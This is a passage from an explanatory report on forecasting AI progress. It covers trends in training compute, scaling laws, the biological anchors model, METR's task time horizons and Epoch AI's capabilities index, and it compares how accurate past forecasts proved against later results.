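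Moravec had described something similar, in which factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's would do the learning and the manufacturer would copy the results into every robot. But the $1,000 forecast left out the cost of training. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. A computer with the speed Moravec estimated for the brain would need about 160,000 years to do that, and a factory computer 1,000 times as fast would need about 160 years.

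### How fast training compute has grown

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) was the first widely read attempt to measure training compute. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than tenfold a year. Between 1959 and 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

Where a research paper gave enough detail, the team counted the operations directly. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the days of training, and assumed that the chips usually ran at a third of their maximum speed. The two methods agree to within 10% for AlexNet, the image-recognition network that begins the series. The estimates were probably accurate enough, since an error of a factor of two or three hardly matters in a series that grew 300,000-fold.

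The slope was less reliable. The series ended with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two DeepMind game-playing programs that used an unusually large amount of computing for their time. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations in 2017. If computing had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run 31 months later would have been about 550 times as big. OpenAI's GPT-3, released then, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, only twice as many. As with cost trends, an unusual value at the end of a short series distorted the forecast.

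Epoch AI later judged OpenAI's estimate too aggressive and found evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it. Data for 2012 to 2022 give a doubling time of 5.7 months. In Epoch AI's latest figures, from November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% range four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. Growth has thus been fairly steady for more than a decade, at roughly half the annual rate OpenAI reported.

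Doubling computing power every 3.4 months was also too expensive to sustain. OpenAI noted in 2018 that the largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars and that cost would eventually limit growth. But it thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and looked at what would happen if it continued. Even if chips kept improving at their recent rate of 49% a year, hardware spending would have to rise almost eightfold a year, from $5 million to more than $130 billion in five years.

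The current growth in training compute also depends on spending. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year and chips' performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which together increase training compute about fivefold a year. A forecast of training compute is therefore mostly a forecast of spending, which follows no physical law and which companies can cut at any time. If costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, a $1 billion training run today would be followed in four years by one costing about $150 billion.

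The length of training runs could also limit growth in training computing power. Epoch AI estimates that runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. The longest runs should reach that limit around 2027. Unless developers then add chips faster, growth in computing power would slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6.

The supply of chips may matter more. The capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than that because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips, which they can't do forever. Once they hold most of the chips, as Epoch AI points out, their growth will depend on total production, which would be hard to speed up when companies already invest nearly $1 trillion a year in AI. Over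 five years, compute growing 5-fold a year would increase about 3,100-fold, compared with only about 100-fold at 2.5-fold a year.

AI's need for electricity makes its computing power easier to forecast in the near term. The largest AI data centres draw almost a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, and take around two years to build. Much of the computing power developers will have in 2028 is therefore already under construction. Meta's Hyperion site should have the capacity of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at the largest site today. Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030. Extrapolating further ahead can easily go wrong, as it did for the Metaculus forecasters who overestimated computing power.

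### From compute to error to ability

A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that links this error to the model's size, data and training compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The other two terms shrink by a constant percentage each time N or D doubles, much as costs do under Wright's law.

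The team estimated E at 1.69, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For its own model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so ten times the compute is enough to train 3.2 times as many parameters on 3.2 times as much text, which lowers the predicted loss to 1.86.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss with a simpler formula whose only input was compute. According to its 2023 technical report, the company made the forecast shortly after training began, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the forecast was very close to the actual loss. Few technology forecasts have worked over such a large range.

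A loss of 1.86 does not directly measure whether a model can write a program, so OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI showed a very accurate forecast for one group and reported that the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI recorded these forecasts before training finished, but outsiders saw them only afterwards, and a company is more likely to publish forecasts that worked.

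The same report gives an example of a trend that reversed. One test checks whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Earlier models did worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

Later research suggests that GPT-4's coding forecast was one of the easier cases. Lourie, Hu and Cho (*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance improved predictably with scale in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes, such as using a different dataset to measure the loss, could alter the pattern completely. Forecasts can still work when developers train a series of small models in the same way as the large one. Bhagia and colleagues (*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, 2024) trained such a series with about 1% of the large models' compute and predicted the large models'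 scores on four multiple-choice tests to within two percentage points.

But developers also change how they train models. Reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's index of AI capability has since risen more than twice as fast as it did for earlier kinds of model, while training compute stayed on its old trend. Someone who knew in 2023 exactly how much compute developers would use in 2026 could still have badly underestimated how capable the models would be.

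### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, combined all these steps into one model in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. The model estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's.

**Compute required.** Cotra estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and raised this to 10¹⁶ for an AI system, mainly because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. A neural network of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and scaling laws suggested it would need about 10¹³ training examples. If each example takes H seconds of experience, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × H = 10²⁹ × H operations. Cotra's fuller calculation, which used a range for each input, was centred on about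 ten times as much.

H, the "effective horizon", is how much experience the system needs before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word it may be about a second. For learning to do scientific research it could be years. Cotra used three ranges for H and added three other ways of estimating the requirement. Epoch AI gives these medians, which assume the algorithms of 2020:

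| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain does by age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | H of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | H of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | H of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

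Cotra gave the three horizon anchors a combined weight of 65%, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six were too low.

Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025 and that this number would double every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would also halve the compute required every two to three years.

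For each year, the model calculates the chance that developers can afford to train transformative AI as the share of the range of possible compute requirements that falls below the amount they can afford. This gave about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 after judging that the reasons to expect transformative AI earlier than the model implied roughly balanced the reasons to expect it later.

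### What a tenfold error does to the date

Under Cotra's assumptions, 4 × 10²⁶ operations are affordable in 2025. If transformative AI needs 10³² operations, the short-horizon median, the gap is a factor of 250,000, or about 18 doublings. Falling prices and better algorithms each add 0.4 doublings a year (assuming algorithmic progress halves the computation needed every 2.5 years), and rising spending adds 0.5, for a total of 1.3. At that rate, closing the gap takes about 14 years, until 2039.

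If the requirement is ten times larger, developers need another 3.3 doublings, which take about 2.6 years and move the date to 2041. If it is ten times smaller, the date is 2036. After spending reaches its limit, around 2042 on these assumptions, a tenfold change in the requirement moves the date by about four years.

A tenfold error about the brain therefore changes the forecast date little, because the other factors grow exponentially. Errors in their growth rates matter more. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an estimate that effective compute, which combines training compute with better algorithms, has grown 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, the example's date moves from 2039 to 2030, and a tenfold change in the compute requirement moves it by only a year.

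The blog concludes from similar reasoning that the choice of anchors hardly matters, partly because the highest and lowest cancel out. That holds when the anchors are averaged, but the choice matters to someone who has to pick between them. The short- and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of 100,000, equivalent to at least 13 years at Cotra's rates. One reader who adjusted the inputs got a median of about 2055, and another remembers getting roughly 2030.

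### What Cotra got right and wrong

The compute forecast was very accurate. Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025, and Cotra's inputs implied 4 × 10²⁶. Some of this accuracy was luck. Cotra decided in 2022 that the starting figure for operations per dollar had been nearly ten times too low, so other errors probably offset this one.

Superforecasters did worse on the same inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* translates answers from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into Cotra's terms. The superforecasters expected far too little spending on the largest training run and thought computing prices would take 4.1 years to halve. Cotra had assumed 2.5 years, and the recent halving time for AI chips is 1.7 years. The tournament asked about widely used processors in general, so the comparison is imperfect, but extending the trend was clearly more accurate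 here.

Cotra's largest error was about algorithms. The main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which reported the 44-fold efficiency gain that the tournament's forecasters debated. At that rate, the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can't directly optimise for something that doesn't exist yet.

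That adjustment made the forecast worse. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months. The unadjusted 16-month trend would have moved the example's date from 2039 to 2036, but it would also have been much too slow. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AlexNet's task was easy, so researchers had less room to improve on it than on the hardest problems. Cotra acknowledged spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

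Algorithmic progress remains hard to measure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates the annual improvement at 16 to 60 times for 2023–2025, compared with about three times in earlier research. It measures how quickly developers can match an ability that someone else has already reached, and includes gains from training after the main run. Developers can learn from the first system to reach that level, so this is probably faster than progress at the frontier. Still, the gap between 3 and 16 times a year leaves forecasters without a well-measured trend to extend.

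The forecast date has moved several times. In 2022 Cotra changed the median to about 2040, partly by lowering the bar from AI that could do almost any remote job to AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

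The match between 2030 and current opinion is weak evidence for the method, although Astral Codex Ten takes it as a good sign. Crox had five more years of data than Cotra, and the people whose opinions it matches had seen the same data. The result does show that the original range was too narrow, because Cotra's model gave only about an 8% chance of a date before 2030. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identified one cause, the model's use of single values instead of ranges for uncertain growth rates.

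### The judgements inside the model

Combining prices with spending and reading off a probability for each year are mechanical steps. But the weights on the anchors are judgements, and Cotra could not have determined from data whether the evolution anchor should get 10% or 1%. The definition of transformative AI is also a judgement, and changing it was one of the main reasons for the ten-year revision in 2022.

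The least obvious judgement in Cotra's model is the comparison between human designs and nature's. Cotra estimated that machines were a few hundred times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* quotes the reader David Schneider-Joseph, who pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. Yet the model uses the result as a measurement of 2020's algorithms. At the rate of algorithmic progress Cotra assumed, 20 years should change the computing power required about 250-fold.

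Two critics had more general objections. The writer Nostalgebraist argued that a complicated model could depend on one or two guesses, and was right about the example given, the estimate of algorithmic progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded MIRI, distrusted the anchors altogether and expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. But most progress since 2020 has come from larger training runs and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed, although reasoning models were a change the model did not account for.

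### Which steps have been predictable

Sarma and colleagues consider compute trends predictive, but want independent researchers to test the models that forecasters build on them. The record supports this distinction between the trends and the models. The price of computing has been predictable for decades, and the loss of a large model can be predicted from small ones trained in the same way. Training compute has also followed a steady trend since 2012, but only because spending rose so quickly, so the trend is a much safer guide to 2028 than to 2035.

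Useful abilities have been far less predictable from compute, and forecasts of algorithmic progress have been wrong by enough to shift the predicted dates by a decade. The amount of compute that transformative AI requires is still unknown. Biological anchors replaced a guess about a date with a guess about this amount, which was an improvement because people could check and correct the other inputs.

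## Extrapolating measured AI capability

Forecasters can avoid the uncertain step of inferring AI capability from compute by extrapolating capability directly. They need a measure that keeps rising as AI systems improve, but most benchmark scores can't go above 100%. METR's time horizon avoids this limit by measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks on one open-ended scale. Both measures have risen steadily enough for people to extrapolate them, and some of those extrapolations are now old enough to check against later results.

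### From human working time to a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can mark, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI system then attempts each task six times and is scored on whether it succeeds, not on how long it takes.

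For each system, METR fits a curve that links the chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A higher α means a more capable system, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.69, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. A system with even odds on two-hour tasks would then have odds of 2 to 1 on one-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, on half-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is therefore two hours, and its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* considers the 80% horizon more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

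A model may consistently succeed at some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the system's release date and fits a straight line. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

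The human completion times are a weak point. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timing for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worse for long tasks, which matter most for recent systems. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

### Which years to extrapolate

The seven-month figure covers the whole period, but progress has been faster in recent years. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it published doubling times for several periods:

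| Models included | Old set of 170 tasks | New set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row barely reflects the change in tasks, because METR reused its old results for the earliest models. In the other rows, changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

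The choice of years has a large effect on the forecast. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Extending this by 13 months to the end of 2026 gives:

5 hours × 2^(13/7) = 18 hours, with a doubling time of seven months

5 hours × 2^(13/4) = 48 hours, with a doubling time of four months

The 89-day doubling time would give about 109 hours. The gap between forecasts using seven-month and four-month doubling times grows from a factor of 2.6 after 13 months to about 15 after three years.

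A forecaster can reasonably extrapolate from either a long record or a short one. A long record averages out unusual models, but it may include years in which developers built AI differently. A short record reflects current methods, but forecasters can mistake a temporary surge for a lasting change, as happened with OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for training compute.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), published in August 2025, put the doubling time of AI time horizons at 135 days that year, 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon by then was a real possibility, because developers were greatly expanding training on problems with checkable answers. GPT-5 fell far short, so there were also good reasons in 2025 to be wary of forecasts of a sudden jump.

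METR published the seven-month doubling trend in March 2025, so it can be tested against later models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. Extending the trend by nine months gives 137 minutes, but Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same tasks. The trend forecast was too low by a factor of about two (a log error of −0.75), but it was much closer than a no-change forecast (−1.64). A four-month doubling time would have given 266 minutes.

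This result did not settle which trend to use, because the old trend's forecast was within METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5, which ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model and now works at METR, forecast a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the estimate to allow for the possibility that the recent, faster trend would continue.

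In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

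On 20 November, METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

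For November 2026, a year after Opus 4.5, the long-run seven-month trend gives 16 hours and the recent four-month trend gives 40, about a working week. The recent trend was clearly the better guide. Cotra's median was also too low, even though it was for a date more than a month later. It improved on the long-run trend but stayed too close to it, a mistake Todd had made a year earlier.

Cotra's revised guess may be too high. At one doubling every 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 100 takes nearly five months. The comparison is also inexact, because METR changed the tasks and most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

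### When the tasks run out

The interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, was so wide because of saturation. The tasks used to measure time horizons only go up to a certain length, although a time horizon has no maximum. By Cotra's count, the set had 19 software tasks lasting more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The fitted curve therefore crossed 50% at a length where METR had very few tasks, so small changes in the results could move the crossing point a long way. The top of the interval was about 12 times the bottom, compared with about four times for Opus 4.5.

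By May 2026, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Forecasters could still extend the trend past 16 hours, but for the next six months they could not check it properly on METR's tasks.

Longer tasks solve only part of the problem. Cotra doubts that a time horizon works as a measure for very long projects. A month's work on a website is much easier to divide among several people than debugging one failing test, and may really be a collection of shorter tasks. METR already excludes obvious collections, counting a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If most large projects can be divided this way, a system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself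 take two months.

Equal increases in the horizon don't always represent equal progress at the short end either. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, and found that difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so models crossed this easier range during the years when the trend sped up. That may have exaggerated the speed-up, but it can't explain all of it, since the horizon then rose from one hour to more than five by November 2025, doubling in less than four months each time.

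### Combining many benchmarks

Ordinary benchmarks saturate faster than METR's tasks, and their percentage scores are misleading even before that. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch AI's index, model a score as an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. In this invented example, capability rises by the same amount every year, and a forecaster predicts each score by drawing a straight line through the previous two:

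| Year | Actual score | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | – |
| 2 | 12% | – |
| 3 | 50% | 22% |
| 4 | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 98% | 126% |

The forecast is much too low in year 3 and impossible in year 5, although progress was steady throughout. Someone looking only at the percentages might think that AI had a breakthrough in year 3 and stalled in year 5. Scores on real benchmarks can also level off below 100% because some of the questions contain mistakes.

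To build the index, Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that were scored on the benchmarks used for each, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. The researchers set the scale's zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy benchmark of common sense. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

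Ho and colleagues did not use release dates to estimate capability, yet the best models' scores rose in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). This is consistent with exponential growth in time horizons, because the researchers found that the index tracks the logarithm of the horizon closely (R² = 0.85). Their conversion is:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

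A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, doubling it about every four months. A forecaster who says AI capability is growing linearly and one who says it is growing exponentially may therefore be describing the same data on different scales.

Extending the index also predicted later data well. Adding 15 months of progress at 0.55 units a year to the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, gives 3.34 in November 2026, which converts to about 38 hours. This is very close to the working week that METR's update reported. The match is partly luck, since the ends of the 95% interval for the growth rate would give about 24 and 66 hours.

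Ho and colleagues also extended the line to October 2028, when it reaches about 4.4 units. This equals roughly 1,900 hours under the same conversion, or nearly a year of full-time work, which is far outside the range of horizons used to fit the conversion. The growth rate may not hold either. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the pace has about doubled since October 2025 on a version of the index that Anthropic uses internally.

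The index treats capability as a single number, which hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the index predicts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that involves images. The index's difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also uncertain and probably too high, because few models have scored well on them yet. These errors matter more for forecasting a particular ability than for tracking overall progress.

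### A forecast that assumed acceleration

Seven-month and four-month trends both have a constant doubling time. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, progress instead speeds up as AI begins to automate AI research. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months (4 / 0.1 = 40). With a constant doubling time, the horizon is finite at any given date. The two curves can therefore look alike for a year or two and then lead to very different forecasts.

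In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the scenario they had co-written. They gave each measurable prediction for 2025 a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July, with more data, they revised this to about 75%.

The result depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions. They first grouped the predictions into categories, and different ways of doing this gave 58% to 66%. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they think this is a worse measure.

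The results also varied by subject. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. AI had also sped up software research less than predicted, mainly because the scenario's estimate of the speedup in early 2025 was already too high.

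The grade for a time-horizon forecast can depend heavily on which version of the forecast is used for comparison. The 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasters' own model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in their originally published graph, which contained an error and showed a faster path. Readers in 2025 saw that graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast, while 1.04 is more useful for judging the model behind it.

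*AI 2027* was graded by the people who wrote it, and the grade was not especially flattering. The result is evidence against the speed of the scenario, but not against acceleration in general. Progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* predicted but, on time horizons, faster than the trend of doubling every seven months. A constant doubling time of about four months would have been closer, and METR's public figures so far can be explained without the doubling time shrinking further.

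### Why the growth rate is sturdier than the level

Multiplying all the human times by the same factor changes the models' horizons but not their growth rate. If METR's timings were all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the number of months between doublings would be unchanged. On a logarithmic chart, the line would move up without getting steeper.

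ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested METR's trend by allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

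An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the newest models' time horizons would be underestimated. Measured horizons rose by about 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. If the true figure were 7.5, the doubling time would be 13% shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test for such an error without more data from METR.

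The reanalysis also kept METR's choice of tasks. Changing the tasks in January 2026 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about 20%, more than any change to the human completion times did. The growth rate is therefore fairly stable for a given set of software tasks and period, but less stable when either changes.

### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

In November 2026 the author and investor Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) that extrapolated horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' use of AI. Faisal reports that Naam put the horizon at 80% success at about nine minutes in Google's data and 16 minutes in OpenAI's after an adjustment. Naam also converted the Epoch AI index scores of the same companies' models to METR horizons, which were 41 times as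 long as the horizon in Google's data and 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's. The horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too long for both.

Much of this gap is consistent with METR's description of its own measure. Its tasks have clear instructions and a definite test of success, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. METR also times people who are new to the project, and they take longer than an employee who knows it well. A task rated at two hours in METR's data might therefore take an OpenAI employee much less time. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

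Naam lists three criticisms of the argument, one of which is that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong measure to convert. But the converted figure, 33 times 16 minutes, is an 80% horizon of about nine hours. That is not obviously inconsistent with the 50% horizon of about a working week that METR found directly, since an 80% horizon is always much shorter than a 50% one. Errors in the conversion therefore probably don't explain most of the gap.

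Another criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Such a lead would not affect the factors of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with its own data. It could help explain Naam's larger factor of 133, which compares the best models' estimated horizon on 1 September, 26.7 hours, with OpenAI's internal figure.

The criticism about impossible tasks could matter much more. Suppose 15% of employees' requests were impossible, perhaps because they relied on missing information. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an AI system would have to complete 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of success of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If the odds halve each time a task doubles in length, the system's 80% horizon would be only a quarter as long. With 19% impossible, it would be about a twentieth as long, and with more than 20%, the system could not reach 80% at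 any task length. So impossible requests could explain a large part of the gap, but only if they make up nearly a fifth of all requests.

Naam's finding about growth is harder to answer. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. If METR's tasks differed from real work only by a constant factor, the two horizons should have grown at the same rate. Four months is a short period, and employees may have given the models harder requests as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. But forecasters can't predict when AI will take over ordinary work simply by dividing METR's horizon by 33 and assuming the same growth rate.

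Other tests from the same month also found a gap. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. According to Faisal, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original tasks.

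METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as borderline on the design task, an improvement on a year earlier, when every model was clearly below the required standard. But METR has too few tasks of this kind to show how quickly models are improving at them.

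## How much weight to give each method for AI

*Demand Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2012), a review of experiments that compared forecasting methods, recommends extrapolating when there is plenty of data and using structured ways of asking people when there isn't. AI forecasting involves both situations. Training compute has grown steadily since 2012. METR's time horizons go back only to 2019, and their growth has sped up since. There is no past data series for forecasting the first AI system that could replace a company's human researchers.

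### Conditions that favour each method

In Farmer and Lafond's error formula, misjudging the slope accounts for t/(t + m) of the error variance when a forecaster has m years of data and looks t years ahead. With 14 years of data, as for training compute, that share is 7% for a forecast one year ahead and 42% for one ten years ahead. With three years of data, roughly the length of the faster time-horizon trend, the shares are 25% and 77%. So the time-horizon trend deserves a lot of weight in a forecast for next year and much less in one for 2036. The formula also assumes that the underlying rate won't change, which is harder to believe over ten years than over one.

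A long, stable trend is a poor guide if it measures the wrong thing. METR's tasks are cleaner than most office work, so a forecaster who wants to know when AI will do a particular job must also estimate how much that difference matters. Estimating it separately probably helps, since Green and Armstrong report that splitting an uncertain quantity into parts reduced errors by 42% across 15 tests. Their example multiplies the size of a market by a brand's share of it, and the gain may be smaller for AI. Forecasters could apply the method by extrapolating the measured trend and asking experts only about the difference between METR's tasks and the job.

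Experts deserve more weight when they know something that the published data don't show, but many don't. In a 20-year study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which Green and Armstrong cite, 284 experts made more than 82,000 forecasts on subjects such as economic growth and public spending. Their forecasts were barely more accurate than those of non-experts and less accurate than those of simple models. Green and Armstrong think unaided experts do well mainly when they forecast similar, well-understood situations many times and get good feedback.

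Staff at AI companies have a clearer advantage, because they can test models months before anyone else. METR's researchers had some of this early information when they wrote their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

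Private information doesn't always settle a question, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Private information should also help less with longer-range forecasts. An unreleased model provides good evidence about what the public will be using in six months, but hardly any about 2035.

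### How often trends break

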